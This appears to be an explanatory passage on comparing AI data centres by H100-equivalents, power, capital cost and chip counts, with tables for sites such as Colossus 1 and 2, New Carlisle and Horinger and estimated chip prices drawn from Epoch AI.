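You can't tell from an H100-equivalent total whether the chips can work together. A company can serve chatbot users from machines scattered around the world, but a large training run needs fast links between its chips. Even chips counted at one site may not form a single cluster, since Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more buildings, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, that "may or may not be networked together". Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it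 doesn't show where the rest is.

### Gigawatts, dollars and chip counts

Companies often describe their data centres by power or cost instead of computing capacity. Ranking sites by power or cost can give a different order from ranking them by computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt and per dollar.

| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Capital cost | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
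|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | H100, H200, B200 | 276,000 | 340 | $12.9 billion | 810 |
| Colossus 2, October 2025 | GB200 | 278,000 | 239 | $9.1 billion | 1,160 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | GB200, GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 | $35.8 billion | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Trainium2 | 820,000 | 1,037 | at least $35 billion | 790 |
| Horinger | Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 170 | $6.4 billion | 480 |

IT power is the electrical capacity a site needs for its computing hardware. The first two rows show the effect of a new chip generation most clearly. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives that site almost the same 8-bit capacity as the first phase of Colossus 2, but Colossus 1 is 42% larger when measured in megawatts or dollars.

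New Carlisle, an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, ranks above Colossus 2 by power but has about a quarter less 8-bit capacity. Its lead is larger by chip count, with about 1.25 million chips if they are all Trainium2s, nearly three times as many as Colossus 2. Horinger has 26% of Colossus 2's chips and 18% of its power and cost, but a smaller share of its H100-equivalents.

Power is a useful measure because companies sometimes disclose it and outsiders can estimate it from cooling equipment, but it understates growth in computing capacity. OpenAI's data-centre power capacity rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its estimated H100-equivalents rose 17-fold. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months in H100-equivalents and every ten months in power.

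A figure in megawatts also depends on which equipment it counts. The 440,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 have a combined power rating of about 590 megawatts. Including the rest of the servers and the network equipment raises the total to 946 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses would raise it to about 1,320 megawatts, assuming the whole site uses 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes this ratio by default for companies other than the largest cloud providers.

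Dollars are a poor measure for comparing companies that buy different chips:

| Chip | Estimated price | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | $6,100 |
| NVIDIA GB300, per GPU | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| NVIDIA H100 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | $26,000 |

For $10 billion, Google could get about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of TPU v7s, while a buyer of GB300s would get 0.6 million. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so they don't pay NVIDIA's profit margin. These prices exclude servers and buildings. At Colossus 2, the GPUs account for only about half of the $35.8 billion cost.

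H100-equivalent totals are often estimated from power, so they don't provide an independent check on it. In *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, Cottier (2026) calculated most site totals by multiplying each site's power by the efficiency of the chips it probably contains. A gigawatt of IT power supports about 810,000 H100-equivalents with Colossus 1's mix of chips and 1.18 million with Colossus 2's, so a wrong guess about the chips can change the total by almost half.
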